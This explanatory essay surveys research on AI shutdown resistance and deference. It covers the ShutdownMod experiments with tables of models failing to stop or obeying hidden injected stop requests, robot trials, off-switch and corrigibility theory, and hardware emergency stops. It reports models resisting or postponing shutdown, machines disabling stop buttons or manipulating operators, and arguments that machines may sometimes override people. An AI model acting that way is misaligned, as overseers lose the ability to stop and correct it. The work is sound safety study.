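In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested seven newer models that October. They cut recordings of software tasks off partway, inserted a request to stop and recorded what the model did next. In the main test, with 63,000 trials, the model could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from its operator. A smaller test had no signatures. In a third, the researchers hid a stop request in a file that the model read during its work. An outsider might have put it there, so the right response was to carry on.

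The table shows the results for Terminal-Bench 2, a set of tasks that a model performs by typing commands to a computer.

| Model | Did not stop, signature available | Did not stop, no signature | Stopped for a hidden request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
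| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Without a signature, the models could not verify who had sent a stop request. Gemini 3.1 Pro usually stopped for its operator, but it also stopped for most of the hidden requests. Fable 5 ignored nearly all the hidden requests and almost a quarter of the operator's. With the signature check, every model here except DeepSeek V4 Pro failed to stop less often.

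In the main test, models stopped most often when the request said that the task had been cancelled. A drive to survive doesn't predict this, but the other two explanations do, because a cancelled task leaves nothing to finish. Some models carried on even after confirming the signature. Kimi K3, for example, verified a scheduled shutdown and then asked to postpone it because it had not yet submitted its finished work. Doubt about who sent the request doesn't explain this, although the test offered postponement as an option, which may have looked like permission.

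These low rates cannot be compared with those of Schlatter and colleagues, because Biyani and colleagues tested whether a model complies with a request and gave it no opportunity to tamper with its shutdown mechanism. Operators can still shut down a model that ignores a request and keeps working.

Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test. In Google DeepMind's runs without an instruction to allow shutdown, Gemini reasoned in writing about whether the shutdown message was part of the puzzle in a third of the cases where it failed to comply. Biyani and colleagues partly addressed this by using recorded conversations with real software developers, which were harder for other language models to identify as tests. The models being tested still failed to stop in 1.4% of those trials.

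### Robots with a fault and a reason to continue

None of these experiments involved a faulty machine. In the most relevant test, a person would order a robot to stop while it had a fault, such as an overheating motor, and an unfinished task. No published experiment appears to combine all three, though several include some of them.

*Agentic AI for Robot Control* (2026) describes a robot, controlled by a language model, that had to visit three places while its simulated battery ran low. In repeated trials, the model interrupted the mission and returned the robot to the shelter to recharge. It prioritized the robot's condition over the task, but nobody had ordered it to stop. The trials also showed that if the battery ran low just after the robot set off, the robot could keep moving away from the charger until it had completed that movement.

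In *Butter-Bench*, Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues (2025) put models in charge of a small wheeled robot in an office. They let the robot's battery run low, led the model to believe that the charger was broken, and offered to fix it if the model disclosed confidential information. Claude Opus 4.1 sent a picture of a laptop screen, perhaps without understanding that it was confidential. GPT-5 declined to share what was on the screen but revealed where the laptop was. The experiment tested whether a fault could be used to pressure a model, but did not test whether the model would accept a shutdown.

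In an earlier incident with the same robot, the charging dock malfunctioned while the battery was running down. Claude Sonnet 3.5, repeatedly ordered to dock, produced pages of melodramatic text about its predicament. Sharrock and colleagues could not reproduce this with newer models. Although this happened only once, it suggests that a fault can make a model behave in ways that would not appear in tests on a working robot.

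*AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time* (Tom's Hardware, September 2026) describes 300 trials that tested whether models would refuse dangerous tasks. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 attempted 158 of 160 tasks that did not involve stabbing a doll. Overheating robot arms ended 25 of the 300 trials, but those 25 trials don't show how the models would have responded to a person's order to stop.

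A proper experiment would compare healthy and faulty robots, with and without an unfinished task, and give all of them the same order to stop. It would also need more than ten trials, because distinguishing a resistance rate of 10% from one of 30% by the usual statistical standards would take about 60 trials in each condition.

### A stop outside the model's reach

In Palisade's experiment, pressing the button started a software shutdown at the robot's next action instead of cutting the power. The model could change the software that would carry out the shutdown, so it had both the time and the access to interfere.

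Pressing a conventional emergency stop button opens contacts in a circuit that must stay closed for the motors to have power. The circuit does not pass through the computer that runs the language model, so the model's output cannot close it again. Because a contact can weld shut, safety circuits often use two in series. In *AI robots can go rogue*, Barez (2026) recommends a physical emergency brake of this kind, along with zones around people that a robot's arms cannot enter. He argues that such protections should not depend on the AI being right.

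This design takes away the model's ability to interfere with a stop, so it makes sense whichever explanation of resistance is correct. It would also work against an ordinary software fault like the one that kept Spirit running or the one that left Galaxy 15 unresponsive to commands.

Designers who need a controlled stop, for instance so that a legged robot can lie down before it loses power, can put the stop function on a separate safety controller. The model can request movements from the controller but cannot reprogram it, and the controller cuts the power if the robot has not stopped within a set time. Restricting the model to a fixed list of commands also helps. The robot in *Agentic AI for Robot Control* worked this way, and its designers credited the restriction with keeping its behaviour safe. The list must not include any command that can change the stop function indirectly, such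 as one that edits files.

A mobile robot may still be able to avoid a hardware stop. It could move away from a person reaching for the button on its back, or block a button on the wall. A handheld transmitter can prevent this if the motors have power only while the robot receives its signal, but radio interference will then cause needless stops. If the model runs on a remote server, cutting the robot's power leaves the model running, possibly in control of other machines, so operators need a separate way to stop it.

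Testers should press the shutdown button while the model has an unfinished task. They should then compare the robot's software with a trusted copy, because the model could allow that shutdown but have already changed the code that handles the next one.

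## Whether a machine that detects a fault should defer to people

Engineers can put a stop function beyond a machine's reach, but they still have to decide what the machine should do with an order that it could decline. The main argument for deference, which means leaving the final decision to a person, including the decision to stop, starts from the fault itself:

1. The fault may lie in the machine's own sensors or reasoning.
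2. The machine cannot always tell whether it does.
3. People have information that did not come through the faulty part.

If all of this is true, the machine's confidence that it should carry on is weak ground for refusing an override.

### Testing the argument from self-doubt

DART's wrong position estimate and Remote Agent's deadlock both support the claim about sensors and reasoning. But many faults do not affect the computer. A probe with a leaking valve may still reason well about the leak, so the argument for deferring to people is weaker when the machine can show that its reasoning does not depend on the failed part.

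Machines can sometimes show this, because redundant sensors disagree or a memory check fails. However, the software that runs the check may share the fault. A calculation with invented figures shows how much this matters. A machine calculates a 99% chance that it should carry on. It is right that often when its software is sound, but only half the time when its software is faulty. After an alarm, there is a 20% chance that the software is the faulty part. The real chance that the machine is right is then

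0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.5 ≈ 89%.

An operator now orders the machine to stop. If operators give this order in 95% of cases where stopping is right and 5% of cases where it is wrong, the chance that the machine should carry on falls to about 30%. A machine that ignored the possibility of faulty software would still estimate that chance at 84% after the same order, and would refuse to stop.

The weakest premise in the argument for deference is that people have independent information. Controllers see a distant spacecraft almost entirely through its own sensors, and if a bad sensor misleads both them and the software, their order adds very little information. People can also misread good data, as SOHO's controllers did. Deference makes the most sense when people have another source of information, such as a second sensor, a record of earlier behaviour or a direct view of the machine.

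### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) presents the argument as a small mathematical model. A robot is considering an action but does not know the action's value, *U*, to a person. It can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

The robot's only aim is to do what is best for the person. If the person knows *U* and chooses well, they allow the action only when *U* is positive, so waiting keeps the good outcomes and replaces the bad ones with 0. Waiting is therefore never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks *U* could be either positive or negative, even if it is fairly sure the action is good.

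The same reasoning applies to a spacecraft that detects a possible fault during an engine burn. Let continuing be worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −40 with probability 0.1, and stopping be worth 0. Acting alone is worth

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 5.

A person who never errs would stop only the bad burns, which raises the value to 9. If the person makes the wrong choice at rate *e*, whether the burn is good or bad, deferring is worth

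0.9 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.1 × *e* × 40 = 9 − 13*e*.

This is more than 5 as long as *e* is below about 0.31. The spacecraft would be wrong 10% of the time if it always continued. A person who is wrong more often than that can still be worth asking, because the spacecraft's errors have worse consequences.

Deferring to a person is worth less when the answer may arrive too late. If the answer is late with probability *q*, and a late answer is worth 0, deferring to a person with an error rate of 0.05 is worth 8.35 × (1 − *q*). That is better than acting alone only while *q* is below about 0.40. If a late answer is instead worth −10, because the spacecraft misses its orbit, the limit falls to about 0.18.

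Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also derive a general formula for people who err. If the robot's estimate of *U* follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², its incentive to wait is

Δ = σ²*S* − |μ|*C*,

where *S* is the average rate at which the person becomes more likely to allow the action as its value rises, and *C* is the chance that the person overrides the robot's best guess. The robot should wait when Δ is positive. Uncertainty in the robot and good judgement in the person both favour waiting. A person who presses the switch at random has an *S* of zero, so the robot gains nothing by asking.

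Designers cannot simply make the robot as unsure as possible, because a robot with exaggerated doubts does less useful work. The model also covers only one decision and makes the person the robot's only source of information about *U*. If there were another source, the robot might do better to disable the switch, gather the information and then decide for itself. *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists the absence of another source as one of three conditions for the result. The other two are that the robot's uncertainty matches its real error rate and that the person's choices are reasonably rational.

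### When the machine knows something the person does not

In the original off-switch game, the person knows everything relevant that the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) dropped this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* and found that the robot may do best to bypass a perfectly rational person, even though both want the same result.

In one example, an assistant has code for deleting files. The person knows whether their computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows which version the code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and the table shows the value of running the code in each.

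| Person's system | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks without saying which code it has, a person with version 2.0 agrees, but a person with version 1.0 refuses because running the code would lose 1 on average. The average result is 1. If the assistant instead runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code, the average rises to 1.75.

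But if the assistant also tells the person which code it has, the person can run only matching code, and the average rises to 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if one side can pass on everything it has observed, the other can make every decision with no loss. A machine with a fault should therefore send its evidence along with its request. Over a slow radio link, it may be able to send only part of that evidence, and Garber and colleagues show that limited communication can make the best policy less deferential. They also assume that the machine loses nothing by asking, which is rarely true of a spacecraft.

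### The case against unconditional deference

Deferring to a person is a mistake if that person errs often enough. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car should not offer the child an off switch, because the child cannot judge whether the car is driving badly.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models a person who repeatedly gives orders, some of them mistaken, and a robot that uses the orders to estimate what the person wants. If the robot's model of the person is correct, acting on this estimate is on average at least as good as following every order, and better if the person sometimes errs. The robot gains this advantage only by sometimes disobeying.

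Time pressure strengthens this case, because people often have to give a worse answer to reply in time. In the burn example, deferring to a hurried team that always replies in time but errs 35% of the time is worth 4.45, less than the 5 from acting alone. Deferring to a careful team that errs 5% of the time and misses the deadline in 30% of cases is worth about 5.85. When the machine can wait safely, a rule that forces operators to slow down may therefore do more good than letting the machine disobey them.

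Human oversight can also be mainly nominal. *The Law of Stop* (2026) cites Green's study of 41 oversight policies, which concluded that the policies justify the use of algorithms by relying on checks that people cannot perform. The person in charge then takes the blame without having real control. *The Law of Stop* argues that the safest design is sometimes a machine that stops itself before calling a person, or that overrides the person, as certified flight-control systems do. This is a good argument against relying on a nominal supervisor but a much weaker one for a machine that refuses to stop, because a machine that stops itself and calls for help still leaves the next decision to people.

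### Why a faulty machine misuses an exception

The compromise of letting the machine refuse an override only when it is very sure depends on an accurate estimate of the machine's own reliability. If the machine's estimate is wrong, it will also be wrong about when the exception applies.

In the burn example, a small error in the spacecraft's probability estimate is enough to stop it from deferring. If it puts the chance of a good burn at 0.99 when the true chance is 0.9, it values acting alone at 9.5 and deferring to a person who errs 5% of the time at about 9.4, so it carries on without deferring. At the true probability, acting alone is worth 5 and deferring is worth 8.35. The spacecraft therefore loses 3.35 on average, even though the rule it followed was correct for its estimate.

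*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) makes the same objection to the off-switch result. CIRL is the wider framework behind the game, in which a robot learns what people want by working with them. In Carey's example, a robot has a 10% chance of containing a sign error that makes it count a large loss as a large gain. In half of those cases, its preferred action causes people a loss of 50. This happens 5% of the time and lowers the average result by 2.5, which is more than the robot can ever gain.

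A shutdown order does not help if the robot decides whether to follow it, because the faulty robot still expects to gain from carrying on. If the order takes effect automatically, people can achieve an average of 0.9, but the loss returns if the robot can find a route that avoids the point where the order works.

Milli and colleagues also found that a robot whose model leaves out something people care about disobeys too often and can do worse than one that always obeys, whereas including irrelevant factors in the model makes the robot more obedient. They suggest a trial period in which the robot follows every order and checks how well its model would have predicted them. If the model predicts them poorly, the robot keeps obeying. They conclude that robots should eventually judge which orders to follow but should err on the side of obedience for now.

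A trial period can miss a fault in the robot's perception. Carey describes a robot that cannot tell a good action from a bad one and records both under the same name. Its predictions look perfect, so it passes the trial and then performs the bad action every time. If the good action were shutting down, the robot would never obey an order to shut down.

Carey's remedy is a small shutdown module, simple enough to verify, that can override the rest of the system even if the rest contains serious errors. This makes more sense than trying to perfect the machine's estimates of its own reliability, and it resembles the separate computer that could send Europe's cargo ship away from the space station. Any exception to deference is therefore safest as a short rule that people have written and tested, with its own simple sensor if possible, rather than a confidence threshold calculated by the software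 that may be faulty.

### Safely interruptible learning

A machine with a module that can stop it may still learn to avoid being stopped. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) studied this problem in reinforcement learning. Their example is a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside. This lowers the average reward for going outside to 0.5, so the robot may learn to stay indoors, which nobody wanted.

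Orseau and Armstrong treat the interruption as a temporary change in the robot's behaviour, not as part of the task. Some learning methods then ignore it automatically. Q-learning, a standard method, values an action by assuming that the robot will make the best available choice next. It assumes this even when a person forces a different choice, so the robot does not learn that going outside leads to shutdowns. Sarsa, a related method, learns from the choice the robot actually makes next. Interruptions therefore affect what it learns, but Orseau and Armstrong show how to modify it so that they don't.

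The proof has demanding assumptions. The designers must have given the robot a correct reward function, and the robot must be able to reach every situation from every other and try every action any number of times. A robot that has burnt out a motor cannot return to its earlier state and try again. Even under these assumptions, the guarantee holds only in the long run.

The robot must at first ignore some interruptions so that it can explore enough. Under one schedule that satisfies the proof, with its constant set to 1, the robot would still ignore about 7% of them at the millionth step. An operator could repeat the order, and a smaller constant would reduce the percentage, but a stop button that sometimes fails by design is unacceptable on a machine that can injure someone. The method is more useful for training in simulation, where it can keep the robot from learning a bad habit. It does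 not settle whether a trained robot with a new fault should obey.

### Corrigibility

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, asked for more than obedience to a stop command. They call a system corrigible if it:

- tolerates, and preferably assists, attempts to change it or turn it off;
- does not manipulate or deceive its programmers;
- repairs broken safety measures, or at least reports them;
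- preserves people's ability to correct it as it changes itself or builds new systems.

The duty to repair or report matters most for a machine with a fault. A robot that obeys every order but doesn't report a broken stop button meets only part of the definition.

They then tried to build this behaviour into a machine that maximizes a numerical score, and showed that the reward for shutting down is hard to set. In a simple example, normal operation is worth 10, there is a 50% chance the operators will press the shutdown button, and disabling the button reduces the value of the machine's work by 1. Shutting down after a press earns a reward of *c*.

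| What the machine does | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Leaves the button alone | 5 + 0.5*c* |
| Disables the button | 9 |
| Makes sure that someone presses it | *c* |

The machine disables the button if *c* is below 8 and tries to get its operators to press it if *c* is above 10, perhaps by misbehaving on purpose. If tampering loses the machine almost no reward, the only safe value of *c* is 10, the reward it would get for continuing.

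At that value the machine is indifferent to being shut down, so it has no reason to look after the shutdown button. Carey points out that it would use the button's parts for something else if it gained even slightly by doing so. In the example, a gain of 0.1 is enough. The machine would also have no reason to spend effort repairing a broken button, though the definition of corrigibility requires it to.

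Soares and colleagues did not think that making the machine unsure of its goals would solve the problem either. A machine told to maximize people's inner satisfaction might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants work better, yet still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people. The researchers wanted a system that in some sense understands that it may be flawed, but wrote that they were "not even close" to formalizing one.

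Thornley (2024) extended the analysis to a wider class of machines in *The shutdown problem*. Thornley asks for a machine that shuts down when someone presses the button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Three theorems show why this is difficult. Under seemingly modest conditions, a machine that prefers the button to stay unpressed will try to prevent the press. A machine discriminating enough to be useful will often have a preference about whether the button is pressed. The more patient the machine is, the more it will give up now to influence a later press. A probe that must save propellant for years has to be patient, so this trade-off would affect the machines that most need to act alone.

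The theorems show that any solution has to break at least one of the conditions, but they leave open whether the problem can be solved. Thornley later proposed doing this by making the machine neutral about how long it runs. Cullen and colleagues (2026), a team that includes Thornley, trained software in small simulated grids to collect coins efficiently while choosing at random between shorter and longer runs. The software learned to do both almost perfectly.

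Thorstad objects that this neutrality can make a machine give up a great deal. A neutral machine chooses the short run about half the time, however many more coins it could reach by delaying shutdown. The objection seems especially serious for spacecraft, because much of fault protection consists of giving up something now to keep running. Designers would probably have to leave that job to separate software without the neutral preferences.

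### "Revisiting the shutdown problem"

Thorstad's larger argument, published in June 2026, is that neither theory nor experiment yet shows that shutdown resistance is likely to lead to an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. He does not assume that resistance is always bad, and the toddler in the driverless car is a plausible case in which ignoring an off switch would be right. Because the right response may depend on the circumstances, he defines the problem relative to them and concentrates on cases in which carrying on would be catastrophic.

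He gives four reasons why the maths-problem experiment by Schlatter and colleagues does not support the inference to catastrophe. The task involved no significant harm, and this was a single study of one task. Most of the resistance that remained under clearer instructions came from Grok 4, and Google DeepMind's wording eliminated the resistance in the models tested there.

Thorstad argues, against Thornley, that a shutdown request is evidence about whether a machine should keep running. He gives the example of his dog, which prefers to eat something disgusting it has found but drops it when told to. Similarly, a machine might prefer to keep running until someone asks it to stop, then infer from the request that continuing is dangerous. The reasoning in the off-switch game is similar.

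Newer experiments weaken some of these objections. All seven models tested by Biyani and colleagues sometimes failed to stop when they could not verify the request, and the researchers cite at least nine other studies of shutdown resistance or related failures since 2024, so the evidence no longer depends on one task or one model. But failing to stop is not the same as disabling a stop function, and these tests involved no catastrophe either. Researchers could not safely run a test that did, so the lack of direct evidence is expected whether or not the danger is real.

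The best answer to Thorstad is that a fault can leave a machine badly confused about human preferences even if its designers did everything else well. His point about requests assumes that the machine will interpret them correctly, and he says his opponents would have to assume machines that are badly confused about those preferences or largely unconcerned with them. Carey's robot receives the order to stop but carries on because a sign error makes it count the disaster as a success.

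This answer shows that a request may fail as evidence when people most need it to work. It does not show how often such a fault would occur, or that a single confused machine could cause a catastrophe, so Thorstad is still right that the step is unproven. But designers can install an independent stop without that proof, because it has few drawbacks. His demand for stronger evidence is more persuasive against measures that make the machine much less useful, such as neutrality about how long it runs.

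### A robot arm with a failed brake

An industrial arm is holding a 30-kilogram casting 1.2 metres above the floor. Its motors carry the load, and brakes in its joints should take over when the power goes off. The arm's monitor reports that the shoulder brake has failed. An operator who has not seen the report orders the arm to cut its power. If the report is correct and the arm obeys, the casting may hit the floor in about half a second.

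None of the works above discusses this case, but the table shows what each position seems to imply.

| Position | What the arm does |
|---|---|
| Unconditional deference | Cuts the power at once |
| Hadfield-Menell and colleagues | Defers if the operator is likely enough to choose well |
| Garber and colleagues | Reports the brake fault, then lets the operator decide |
| Milli and colleagues | Lowers the load first if its model of what the operator wants is good enough; otherwise obeys |
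| Orseau and Armstrong | Follows the stop routine its designers chose, without learning to avoid it |
| Soares and colleagues | Accepts the shutdown and reports the broken brake |
| Carey | Lets a separate module carry out the shutdown, whatever the main software calculates |
| Thorstad | May be right to delay, depending on the circumstances |

Much of the disagreement comes from the order itself. The operator probably wants the arm to be safe, and cutting the power normally achieves that. Soares and colleagues acknowledge that defining a safe shutdown is difficult in its own right, and for this arm the definition changes when one brake fails.

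The arm and the operator may also have different information. The arm has the brake report, which may be a false alarm, as most alarms for rare faults are. The operator may know that a colleague's sleeve is caught in the arm's wrist, in which case the colleague could lose a hand after even a short delay. If 9% of such brake reports are real, and a dropped casting would do as much harm as a delay in an emergency, lowering the load before obeying is better only when fewer than 9% of the orders are urgent, a share the arm has no good way to estimate.

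The designers can give the operator two commands, an ordinary power-off order and an emergency stop. After a power-off order, an arm with a reported brake fault announces the fault, lowers the casting at 0.25 metres per second and then cuts the power, which takes about five seconds. A separate controller cuts the power after six seconds in any case, in part because the arm's reading that it is lowering the load could also be wrong. The emergency stop cuts the power immediately, and the arm's software cannot delay or prevent this.

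With this design, the arm departs from the literal order for a few seconds. It follows a rule that people wrote, announces that rule, and lets people override it with one press. The arm does not have to judge whether the operator is rational or how far to trust its own reasoning. The emergency stop could still drop the casting, so the designers should also fit a second brake that can hold the casting by itself, or keep people out from under the casting.
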